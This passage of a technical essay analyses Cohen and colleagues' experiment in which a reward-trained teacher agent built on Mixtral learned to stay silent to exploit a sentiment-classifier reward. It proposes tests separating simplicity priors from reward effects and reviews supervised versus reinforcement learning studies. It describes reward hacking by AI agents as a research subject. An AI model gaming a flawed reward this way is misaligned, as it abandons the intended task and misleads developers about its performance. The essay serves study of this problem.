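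The run that reached 80% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of its group's average gain. The other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points, so random rewards usually did very little in this group, though they sometimes produced a large improvement.

Mao and colleagues also trained a slightly later version on prompts in which random tokens replaced the mathematics questions. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. With only random tokens, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction probably brought out ways of answering that training could reinforce by chance. Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean how far and how readily training can improve a model from its current state. The term describes the difference between the two versions but doesn't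 explain what changed inside the model.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also reports that the base model influences whether a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward. In one study, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

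## The experiment in which a rewarded teacher falls silent

Cohen and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that has to stay close to an imitator can still exploit the fact that the imitator gives simple behaviour some probability. In their experiment, training with a flawed reward led a model to adopt a behaviour that its base policy would rarely produce. Training Qwen with random rewards, by contrast, mostly strengthened a habit it already had.

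### The conversation and its reward

Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from Mistral AI, played the student and served as the teacher's base policy. Cohen and colleagues used the version trained only to predict text, so it was an imitator, though not an explicitly Bayesian one.

The teacher and student took turns in a transcript that labelled each message with its speaker. The agent playing the teacher generated tokens until it wrote "Student:" on a new line. Mixtral, playing the student, then generated tokens until it wrote "Teacher:" on a new line. To stay silent, the agent only had to write "Student:" immediately.

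A small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, scored each student message from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher received that score as its reward. The teacher learned to maximise the sum of its rewards over an episode, with early and late rewards counting equally. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The researchers wanted a reward that plausibly goes along with good teaching in normal conversations but that nobody would really want to maximise.

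The agent was a single layer of weights on top of Mixtral. Its inputs were the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers and the fraction of the episode remaining, and it adjusted Mixtral's score for each of the 32,000 possible next tokens.

### A budget instead of a penalty

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a penalty with a fixed coefficient β, but had trouble tuning it. Once the agent found a behaviour with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised β enough to prevent this, the agent never began to improve. For example, if silence earns 7 more reward per episode than ordinary teaching and adds 20 nats of KL divergence, the penalty prevents silence only when β is above 0.35. At that level, the penalty also outweighs the benefit of an early improvement that earns 0.3 and adds 1 nat.

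They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each episode. At every token, the agent chose what fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the system mixed the agent's adjusted probabilities with Mixtral's own in the proportion that gave that much divergence. After the agent picked a token, the system subtracted log(agent's probability / Mixtral's probability) for that token from the budget.

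RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes an older method with a similar aim. The first researchers to train language models on human feedback chose a target KL divergence and let a controller adjust β:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the divergence is 50% above the target, β rises by 2% at each update until the policy moves back. The controller corrects the policy after it has drifted, whereas the budget limits from the start how far the policy can diverge.

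Some developers now use neither a KL penalty nor a KL budget. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained to stay close to a predictive base policy, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that more recent work, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, sometimes omits the KL penalty. Without a penalty or a budget, a model can learn a behaviour even if its KL divergence from the base policy is large.

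The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, increasing the budget from zero over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents as insufficiently optimised because it earned much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore describe only the three agents that had learned to earn a high reward.

### An early cost, then cheap silence

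The 20-nat agents used much of their budget early on to start sending empty messages. The student fell silent too, and each of its empty replies earned 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing between messages, which left room for more replies. Like the switch to silence, this added to the KL divergence only once. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to change the spacing or guarantee silence. They still used almost all of it to make silence more likely, with what the researchers call "moderate success".

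The size of the budget shows that Mixtral's probability for silence must have risen as the silences accumulated, as it does in the Bayes mixture in the theorem about new events. If Mixtral had given silence a probability of one in a thousand every time, 25 silent messages would have used about 173 nats. They can fit into 20 nats only if they use at most 0.8 nats each on average, which corresponds to a probability of at least about 45%. Mixtral is very unlikely to have given silence that much probability at the start of a conversation.

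The student's silence also helped, and it used none of the agent's budget, which covered only the teacher's tokens. The researchers sampled the student's tokens at a temperature of 0.05, which raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the 20th power. If the first token of an empty reply is twice as likely as the best alternative, it becomes about a million times as likely. The student therefore almost always fell silent when silence was even slightly favoured. Each empty reply then raised the probability Mixtral assigned to an empty message from the teacher. At the normal temperature of 1, the student would have written non-empty replies more often.

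The agent's initial settings weaken the evidence from the timing of the KL divergence. In the researchers' plot, a large fraction of the divergence occurs within the teacher's first few messages, as the theorem would lead us to expect. But at the start of training, the agent's target was to use one sixteenth of its remaining KL budget on every token. An agent that met this target would use 64% of its budget in its first 16 tokens and 87% in its first 32, whatever behaviour it was moving towards. Training could change the fraction, but the agents started with a strong tendency to use their budget early.

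The researchers published one transcript for each budget. These were the first two they looked at, although they say they might have picked others if these had been especially unusual. They also mention unusual characters after an end-of-text marker, so the silence was not complete.

### Total KL and KL per token

A KL divergence budget of 20 nats was enough to replace teaching with silence, even though it averages only 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens. As in the earlier example of a switch to lasting silence, the per-token average can make a large change look negligible.

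Cohen and colleagues tested the difference by retraining the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents, though it should have become less frequent for both if the average determined how strange the teacher's behaviour was. The 20-nat agents in the longer episodes had the same average budget per token as the 10-nat agents in the shorter ones, about 0.04 nats, but they were silent much more reliably.

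Longer episodes have a larger share of empty replies because the teacher gives ordinary replies only at the start. Suppose it gives two ordinary replies in the first 56 tokens and then stays silent, with each silent exchange taking ten tokens. In a 256-token episode, 20 of its 22 replies are empty, or 91%. In a 512-token episode, 45 of 47 are empty, or 96%, and the extra silences have almost no downside. The retrained agents had also received 3 million more training steps, so some of the increase may come from extra practice.

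Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL divergence rather than the average per token. In an online discussion of their paper, one reader suggested also checking whether a conversation looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. Each empty message late in a silent conversation is unsurprising given the ones before it, but "the teacher ignored the student throughout" is a very unusual summary. The reader thought a penalty on distance from the true demonstrator would account for this automatically, but accepted that developers can't calculate one.

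### How GPT-3.5 judged the conversations

Cohen and colleagues compared the agents with the base model by showing pairs of transcripts to GPT-3.5-turbo and asking which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Pair | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
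| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

In every pair, the agent with more freedom to pursue reward was chosen less often on both questions. The 10-nat agent looked more complex than Mixtral in 29% of comparisons, which fits the fact that it fell silent less consistently.

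The intervals match a sample of about 300 pairs per comparison. They account for chance differences between transcripts but not for differences between training runs, and each budget had only three runs. GPT-3.5 is an old and fairly weak judge, but telling a silent teacher from a talking one is easy. The judgements confirm that training made the teaching worse and simpler, but they would have been the same whether reward, a simplicity prior or something else had caused the silence.

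### Why reward favours silence

The teacher earned a reward for each student reply, and all the replies had to fit within a fixed number of tokens. This alone gave the teacher a reason to keep exchanges short. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 10 tokens and earns 0.5. An episode then has room for six ordinary exchanges, which earn 5.4 in total, or 25 silent ones, which earn 12.5.

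Ordinary teaching would have earned less than silence even with a happier student, because each reply can earn at most 1 and its six replies could therefore earn at most 6. In a long episode, silence earns more than any style of teaching whose exchanges are more than twice as long as silent ones. Averaging the rewards over the student's replies instead of adding them up would have favoured ordinary teaching, by 0.9 to 0.5.

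The change in spacing also suggests that reward influenced the behaviour. Single and double spacing are about equally simple, so a preference for simple behaviour would not explain the switch. If single spacing shortens a silent exchange from ten tokens to eight, 32 exchanges fit into the episode instead of 25, and the total reward rises from 12.5 to 16.

In the online discussion, the reader who suggested checking several scales also compared the result to adversarial images. The agent, like an attacker designing such an image, searches for whatever most increases a faulty reward while staying close to the base model. The comparison doesn't depend on the behaviour being simple.

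Reward may not fully explain why the agents chose silence over other short exchanges. A teacher who gave one word of praise might have received a few cheerful words in return. If that exchange took 14 tokens and earned 0.9, 18 exchanges would fit and earn 16.2 in total, compared with 12.5 for silence with the same spacing. Cohen and colleagues think silence was probably the best policy for this reward. They may be right, since the agent can't directly control how long the student talks. If they are wrong, the low KL penalty for silence could explain why the agents learned it.

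The simplicity account is needed, if at all, to explain why silence takes so few nats. The reward determines how much an agent gains from silence, but not whether silence fits within 20 nats. An agent that is always silent can stay within that limit even if Mixtral would produce such a conversation only once in about 485 million attempts. The experiment therefore bears on the weak simplicity claim, that simple behaviours are easy to bring out, but does not support the strong claim, that they appear often without reward.

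### Whether the demonstrators were ever this silent

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the 10-nat agents were probably further from the process that produced Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral. Their argument requires an estimate of how often that process produces silent teachers.

Let s be the share of the agent's episodes in which the teacher is persistently silent, and q the share of such conversations in the process that produced the data. If we sort conversations into silent ones and all others, we lose information, so the divergence between the two groups can't exceed the full divergence:

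KL(agent‖data) ≥ s · ln(s/q) + (1 − s) · ln[(1 − s)/(1 − q)]

If the agent is always silent, s is 1 and the right-hand side becomes ln(1/q), which exceeds 10 when q is below e^−10, or about one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is worried about being a bother. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the data even though its budget keeps it within 10 nats of Mixtral.

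This is a reasonable guess about teachers, but the researchers didn't count the conversations with silent teachers in the training data. Mixtral learned to predict text, not to imitate a group of real teachers. Its training text may include blank worksheets, or transcripts that lost some lines when someone copied them from a web page. As text, these could look a lot like conversations with silent teachers.

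The argument also weakens if the agent is not always silent, and the 10-nat agents had only moderate success. The next table shows how rare persistent silence must be in the data for the inequality to give a divergence above 10 nats.

| Share of the agent's episodes with persistent silence | Silence in the data must be rarer than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 96,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

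The 20-nat agents were silent more reliably, but they could also move further from Mixtral. Even if one of them was always silent, persistent silence would have to be rarer than one in 485 million in the data to show that the agent was further from the data than from Mixtral. These calculations ignore every other difference between the agent and the data, so the true divergence could be larger. Still, the conclusion is less secure than the single figure of 22,000 suggests.

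### Which steps the experiment supports

Cohen and colleagues' theoretical argument has four steps. An imitator must assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. An agent trained with rewards can exploit that probability. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple. Finally, an imitator is especially slow to rule out simple behaviours, particularly in new situations.

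The researchers say they did not verify that near-optimal policies are simple. Silence was probably optimal for their reward, but that is not why it is simple. With a different sentiment score or episode length, the best policy might have been complex. The researchers do say, however, that the experiment shows the other three steps can occur in practice.

The experiment best supports the claim that an agent can exploit the imitator, since training turned a talkative base policy into a mostly silent one within a small budget. The claim that the demonstrator would never behave this way depends on the guess about the training data. The claim about special reluctance compares simple and elaborate behaviours, but the experiment measured the nats required for only one rewarded behaviour. If an elaborate routine had earned as much reward within 20 nats, simplicity would have made no visible difference.

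Cohen and colleagues write that the results "do not directly validate the theory", because the base model and the training were both too weak. But they also conclude that training with rewards under a KL constraint will tend to amplify simple behaviours rather than behaviours like the demonstrator's. One reward and one base model are not enough to establish a general tendency. When they published the paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI in 2025, they still described the formal results in the abstract only as "plausibly relevant in practice".

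### Missing comparisons

The researchers didn't vary the reward, so every agent had the same incentive to keep exchanges short. Testing a reward that made silence worthless, or one that favoured a longer routine, would have shown how much of the behaviour depended on that incentive.

The experiment also did not vary how unfamiliar the situation was. The theorem limits the KL divergence incurred by switching after an unprecedented event, but a conversation between a teacher and a student is hardly new to a model trained on a vast amount of text. The teacher's first silences may have made the conversation unusual. If so, the agent had to incur some KL divergence to produce the event before it could benefit from it, and the theorem does not limit that part.

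Every agent also used Mixtral as its base policy, so the low penalty for silence could be peculiar to that model. Some of the behaviour's simplicity could also come from the agent's limits rather than from Mixtral's predictions. The agent's single layer can adjust Mixtral's next token using what Mixtral's activity represents, but it has no memory of its own, so it would struggle with a routine that depended on details Mixtral didn't represent.

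A more specific rival explanation is that language models tend to continue any pattern that repeats, as the loops in reasoning models suggest. Two or three empty messages might by themselves make another likely. A stock phrase could also become more likely each time it is repeated. Suppose "See the textbook" uses 8 nats of a 20-nat budget the first time, 3 the second and almost none after that. A teacher could then repeat it for the rest of the episode without exceeding the budget, even in a completely familiar conversation.

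A habit of copying is hard to distinguish from a simplicity prior here, because a program that repeats one message is short. The two would lead to different predictions for a teacher who answers every message with the next square number, because that rule is also short but never produces the same message twice.

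## Tests that separate simplicity from reward

The teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues earned reward for silence, and silence is also simple, so reward and simplicity both explain what happened. An observation can favour one explanation over another only if the two give it different probabilities. The Bayes factor is the ratio of those probabilities.

### How much one silent teacher can show

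The table uses invented numbers to compare two hypotheses. The first is that the strong simplicity claim is true and reward also affects the model. The second is that only reward affects the model. A Bayes factor above one favours the simplicity claim.

| Effect of silence on reward | Probability of silence if the simplicity claim is true | Probability of silence if only reward matters | Bayes factor if the teacher falls silent | Bayes factor if the teacher keeps talking |
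|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Lowers it | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |

Someone who starts with even odds would be 53% confident in the simplicity claim after seeing a silent teacher in the first experiment, and 94% after seeing one in the second. If the simplicity claim is true, the log Bayes factor averages 0.037 nats in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second, so the second is about 16 times as informative.

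That average is the KL divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions. Cohen and colleagues similarly interpret their limit on KL divergence as a limit on how much evidence an observer should expect to get, from the actions alone, that the agent rather than the base policy is choosing them.

It would take 23 silent teachers in the first experiment to match the evidence from one in the second. That figure assumes the runs are independent, but runs that share a base policy are not.

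The probability of 0.3 in the second row comes from the strong claim. Under the weak claim, silence is already rare and a penalty makes it rarer. If its base probability is one in a million, a reward penalty of 0.1 at β = 0.05 reduces it to about one in seven million. The weak claim and the reward account both predict that the teacher keeps talking, so penalising silence doesn't distinguish them.

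The five tests below are proposals, not published protocols. They follow from the three claims and the theorem about new events. Earlier experiments have included parts of the tests on unrewarded sampling and on changing the reward.

### Sampling the imitator without reward

The most direct test of the strong claim uses the imitator straight after imitation training. Researchers would sample several thousand replies to familiar students and as many to unfamiliar ones, at a temperature of 1, and compare their compressed lengths. The strong claim predicts that replies to unfamiliar students will be simpler and so compress to shorter lengths. There is no reason to expect a difference under the reward account, because the imitator has not yet been trained on reward.

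The weak claim is compatible with either result. If 10,000 samples contain no silence, the researchers can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 3,300. But a language model gives a probability for each token, so they can calculate the probability of silence without sampling, even if it is one in a billion, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up an empty message.

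The main confound is that unfamiliar students may call for shorter replies. A crossed design can remove it by training one imitator on conversations with adults and another on conversations with children, then testing each on both groups. The table shows invented average compressed lengths, in bits.

| Imitator | Replies to adults | Replies to children |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults | 900 | 700 |
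| Trained on children | 840 | 760 |

Comparing the two imitators on the same students shows that novelty shortens replies by 60 bits in both groups, and that adults get longer replies. Testing either imitator alone would mix these two effects, so novelty would appear to shorten replies by 200 bits for the first imitator and lengthen them by 80 for the second.

In a related test, Ivgi and colleagues asked models for more facts than exist and found no general drift towards the simplest output. They sorted the outputs into types instead of compressing them, though compression would miss a simple rule that produces varied output, such as copying a number from an earlier step.

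### Two behaviours the demonstrator never shows

A synthetic demonstrator lets researchers control exactly what the imitator has seen. Suppose a program answers every prompt with 28 letters, each A or B, but never produces 28 As or one particular irregular sequence of 14 As and 14 Bs. After imitation training, the researchers measure the probability the imitator gives each of these two sequences in familiar and unfamiliar contexts.

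If the irregular sequence takes 20 more bits to describe than the constant one, an ideal Bayesian imitator should make the constant sequence about a million times as probable in a new context. The weak claim predicts a large ratio, though not necessarily a million. The strong claim also predicts that the constant sequence becomes common in absolute terms. The reward account predicts no difference. New contexts matter most because in familiar ones the data are evidence against both sequences.

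Letter frequencies can produce a similar ratio without any preference for simplicity. If 60% of the demonstrator's letters are As, a model that has learned only this frequency gives the constant sequence about 290 times the probability of the irregular one. The demonstrator should therefore use both letters equally often.

A habit of copying the last letter would also favour 28 As. The researchers can check for this with a third unseen sequence made of growing runs: A, BB, AAA and so on up to seven As. This sequence also has 28 letters and a short description, but a model that always repeats the last letter would get every change of letter wrong. If the imitator favours only the constant sequence, copying is a better explanation than simplicity.

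The coloured-digit experiments by Marty and colleagues come close to such a test. Separate noise settings control how well each feature predicts the label, and the complexity of the feature in the last column of pixels is set by the number of patterns used there. But all the features appear in the training data, so the experiments measure which rule a network learns among those that help it fit the data, not how much probability it assigns to behaviour it has never seen.

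Their results also point to a confound, because the preferred feature depended on the amount of training data. An imitator trained on a few hundred examples might favour the constant sequence only because it hasn't yet learned the demonstrator's rule. Researchers should repeat the test with several amounts of data and check that the ratio persists after the imitator performs well in familiar contexts.

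### Changing what earns reward

In this test, researchers train several agents from the same base policy and change only the reward. The table shows what each account predicts for unfamiliar students when the KL budget is small.

| What earns extra reward | Reward alone | Reward and the weak claim | Reward and the strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| An elaborate routine | The routine | Mostly ordinary teaching | Ordinary teaching with some silence |
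| Silence and the routine equally | Either one | Silence | Silence |
| Nothing, because reward is constant | Ordinary teaching | Ordinary teaching | Ordinary teaching with some silence |

Rewarding silence and the routine equally is the best test of the weak claim. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the base policy's ratio between any two behaviours that have the same reward. If silence was a trillion times as likely as the routine before training, it should still be a trillion times as likely afterwards. If the agents adopt the routine about as often as silence, the base policy can't have favoured silence by much.

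The main confound is that the agent may never find the routine. A routine with a base probability of 2^−60 would appear only about once in 10^18 samples, so training would never reinforce it. A simplicity prior predicts this result, but a routine can also be rare because it uses unusual words. Researchers could control for word rarity by comparing routines that use the same common words but have descriptions of different lengths. Giving episodes a fixed number of exchanges, rather than tokens, would also remove the advantage that short exchanges gave the silent teacher.

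In earlier experiments, random rewards strengthened Qwen's existing habit of writing code. An increase in silence under random rewards would therefore be weak evidence for simplicity, unless an equally common but more elaborate habit did not increase. The silent-teacher experiment covers only the first row of the table.

### The KL cost before and after a new event

Without training an agent, researchers can measure how many nats a switch to lasting silence would need. They insert 25 empty teacher messages into a transcript and add up −ln of the probability the imitator gave each one. They do this once starting before the new event and once starting after it, then repeat both measurements for an elaborate routine.

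The theorem about new events limits the total number of nats needed for silence only after the event. The weak claim suggests that silence should need fewer nats after the event than before it, because the data are then less direct evidence against silence. The strong claim predicts that even the first silence should need very few, such as 0.69 nats if the imitator gives it a probability of one half. The reward account gives no reason to expect the event to change how many nats silence needs.

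Copying makes the total harder to interpret, but it can't affect the first silence, when there is nothing to copy. Suppose the first silence takes 9 nats before the event and 5 after it, while the remaining 24 together take 3 nats both times. The total falls from 12 nats to 8, and copying explains none of the fall.

General uncertainty is harder to rule out. A strange message may make the imitator less sure of everything, so that every unusual reply becomes more likely. If the elaborate routine also needs 4 fewer nats after the event, the imitator has become less certain but hasn't come to favour simple behaviour in particular. The simplicity claims hold only if the drop in nats is larger for silence than for the routine.

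The content of the event could also affect the result. To control for it, researchers could train a second imitator on data in which teachers respond normally after the event, then give both imitators the same transcript. Cohen and colleagues didn't compare points before and after a new event.

### A regression on reward and complexity

The last test checks whether reward fully explains how training changed the model. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy gives

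log [π(x) / π₀(x)] = r(x)/β − log Z

For a single prompt, Z is the same for every response, so a plot of the log-ratio of trained to base probability against reward should be a straight line with slope 1/β. Researchers can then check whether the complexity of the responses explains any scatter around the line.

Both simplicity claims predict the same result as the reward account here. A simplicity prior is already part of the base probability π₀, so dividing by π₀ removes it. If complexity does explain the scatter, training itself favoured simple responses beyond what reward and the base policy account for.

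Testing the prior requires a second regression, of log π₀(x) on complexity, before any training with rewards. If the imitator had a prior of 2^−K, each extra bit of complexity would lower log π₀(x) by 0.69 nats. Under the weak claim, the slope should be clearly negative for unfamiliar students, but it could be shallower than this.

Incomplete training can look like a preference for simplicity. An agent rarely samples complex responses, so training may leave their probabilities too low for the reward they would earn. They would then fall below the line only because the agent had too little training on them. Researchers could repeat the regression at several points in training to see whether the gap shrinks. They also need responses with similar rewards but different complexity. If every simple response earns a high reward, as silence did for the teacher, the regression can't separate the effect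 of simplicity from the effect of reward.

The formula doesn't apply when developers train without a KL penalty, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a related result for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, training converges to the policy closest to the base policy among those that always earn the reward. If the model can represent any distribution, this means

trained probability of a correct response = its base probability / total base probability of all correct responses

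If 5% of the base policy's responses are correct, each correct response becomes 20 times as likely, regardless of its length. Researchers can then use the regression to check whether simple correct responses became more than 20 times as likely. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that neural networks generally don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

### Supervision and reward on the same task

Several studies have trained matched models by supervision and by reward, then compared them on unfamiliar tasks. The best known is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They first gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which accepts text and images, some supervised fine-tuning. They then trained copies of it with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computation.

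One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The instructions valued jacks, queens and kings at 10 during training and at 11, 12 and 13 in the unfamiliar version. The other task was street navigation, with compass directions such as "north" in training and relative directions such as "left" in the unfamiliar version. The table gives the percentage of games won or navigation steps correct in the unfamiliar versions.

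| Task | Shared starting model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning also did better than supervised fine-tuning when the images were unfamiliar but the rules stayed the same. After training on routes in New York, the models navigated routes in cities around the world. Their success rate rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 11.1% with supervised fine-tuning.

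A preference for simple rules can't by itself explain why only the supervised models got worse. It could have led them to learn "face cards are worth ten" instead of "read the instructions to find out what face cards are worth", since the first rule is shorter and both fit the training data. But the models trained with rewards saw the same fixed instructions, and the shorter rule would have earned them full reward.

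The two groups also learned from different text. The supervised models copied an expert's single-attempt answers. The models trained with rewards learned from their own attempts, up to five per card game, and from a checker's comments. The repeated attempts seem to have helped. In a separate experiment with equal computation, reinforcement learning improved performance on the unfamiliar card game by 0.48 percentage points when the model had one attempt and by 5.99 points when it had ten.

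Chu and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a supervised model on transcripts that included mistakes and the checker's messages. Its performance on the unfamiliar game still fell, and they concluded that the problem lies in supervised fine-tuning itself, not in the data. That conclusion may be too strong, because they varied the attempts but not the instructions.

They also found that reinforcement learning didn't restore performance when it began from a heavily overfitted supervised model that got less than 1% of steps correct under the unfamiliar rule. This fits the idea that reward mainly strengthens behaviour the base policy already produces.

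### Varying the instructions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the supervised models were doing wrong, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban demonstrations came from a search program and always used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the unfamiliar version, the instructions required other symbols, such as the numbers 1 to 4.

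As supervised training continued, success in the unfamiliar version usually rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. But when the models' answers to the new instructions were scored by the old rules, success in Sokoban was close to its level on the original task. The models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions.

The researchers next replaced the four direction words with random words in each training example and explained the meanings in the prompt, so a rule that ignored the instructions no longer fitted the data. Supervised models trained this way did much better with new symbols, and their success under the old scoring fell sharply.

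This experiment changes which rules fit the data while keeping supervised training the same, so it comes closer to testing simplicity than the comparison with reinforcement learning does. A model that prefers the shortest rule consistent with its data should behave as these models did. However, they followed the instructions at first and stopped only after more training, so the shorter rule wasn't their default and they learned it from the demonstrations.

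Lin and colleagues also report that supervised models can match or surpass reinforcement learning when the demonstrations include step-by-step reasoning. But they got that reasoning by training a Qwen model with rewards on each task and keeping only its correct answers, so reward influenced the demonstrations even though the supervised models received none.

### Whose outputs the model learns from

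Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the source of the outputs explains the difference. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then measured how much it forgot on unrelated benchmarks. The supervised and reinforcement learning models received the same questions. In mathematics and science, the supervised models imitated correct answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning models learned from their own answers, with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

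The supervised models forgot much more at similar performance on the new task. To find out why, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. The methods differed in who wrote the answers and in whether the model also learned to avoid wrong ones.

| Source of the answers | Learns only from correct answers | Also learns to avoid wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | Forgets little | Forgets little |
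| Other models | Forgets more | Forgets more |

One method samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with ordinary supervised learning. It behaved much like full reinforcement learning, although it used reward only to select which answers to keep. In another test, a supervised model trained on the outputs of a reward-trained model retained its earlier abilities as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning did.

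The researchers also built a small task in which a network labelled images of digits by parity, so any even digit was a correct label for an even number and any odd digit for an odd one. Pretraining had taught the network to choose at random among the correct digits. One group of supervised networks learned to label every even number "0" and every odd number "1". This rule is very simple, but always choosing "0" is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, from a uniform choice among the five even digits.

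Rewards would have allowed the same rule, but networks trained with them stayed closer to their original behaviour and forgot less. Supervised networks forgot even less when researchers trained them on correct labels calculated to be as close as possible to the original network's predictions. Across methods, the KL divergence from the original network on the new task explained about 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

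These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning finds the simplest solution that earns reward. It seems to find one close to the base policy, which will be simple only if the base policy already favours simple behaviour. However, the experiments measured whether models kept old abilities, not how they behaved in unfamiliar situations.

### Later comparisons with matched data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons gave supervised models too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of task, including science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised models trained on one correct answer per question improved less, whether the answers came from a larger Qwen model or from the reward-trained model.

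But reinforcement learning had generated eight answers per question. The researchers therefore gave the supervised models more data:

- About 39,000 correct answers, matching the number that reinforcement learning had produced, brought them close to the reward-trained model.
- Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total, brought them level with it. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers still contained useful steps.
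- A set of the same total size, with 90% of its answers from the reward-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen model, gave the best results and surpassed reinforcement learning.

The amount and source of the data therefore explain much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning. But the best supervised model learned mostly from a demonstrator shaped by reward, so the result doesn't show what imitation would do without reward.

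Some of the scores may also reflect formatting more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the reward-trained model scored 45.7%. A supervised model trained on one answer per question from the larger Qwen model scored 1.1%, far worse than guessing, most likely because it often gave answers the scoring program couldn't read.

Other work also suggests that the match between the data and the model matters. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on its own outputs to shorten its reasoning. Resampling those outputs throughout training shortened the reasoning quickly and preserved accuracy. Using fixed data with the same supervised objective shortened it only modestly and caused a substantial loss of accuracy. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) similarly argues that what matters is whether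 the training data contain situations the model would reach by itself.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that supervised training on outputs from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. The supervised Qwen model even did better than the reward-trained ones on one unfamiliar science benchmark. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, supervised training converges to a policy that gives zero probability to any strategy no demonstrator used, however simple it is. The Bayes mixture, by contrast, never rules out the silent twins, so whether real imitators leave probability on silence depends on which idealisation they resemble more.

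*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) warns that such comparisons mix differences in optimisation, data and model ability, and that many measure how well models keep old abilities rather than whether they gain new ones. The studies also score accuracy on unfamiliar tasks that have correct answers, which makes it hard to test for simplicity, because a wrong answer could come from a simple rule, an elaborate one or a formatting error.

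A more direct comparison would train four models, separately varying whether a model learns from its own outputs or another model's and whether reward decides which outputs to keep. Researchers would then measure the complexity of each model's replies to unfamiliar students. If reward causes the simple behaviour, it should appear only in the two models trained on outputs selected by reward. If imitation favours simplicity by itself, the two models trained without selection should also give simpler replies.

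Training a model on its own unselected outputs would be especially informative because the average update is zero. Any steady drift towards simple replies would have to come from the training process, not from reward or another model's style. Chance can still remove rare behaviours. A reply with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 5,000 samples, and if it doesn't appear, training on those samples would make it rarer. Researchers would therefore need to check whether rare elaborate replies disappear faster than equally rare simple ones.
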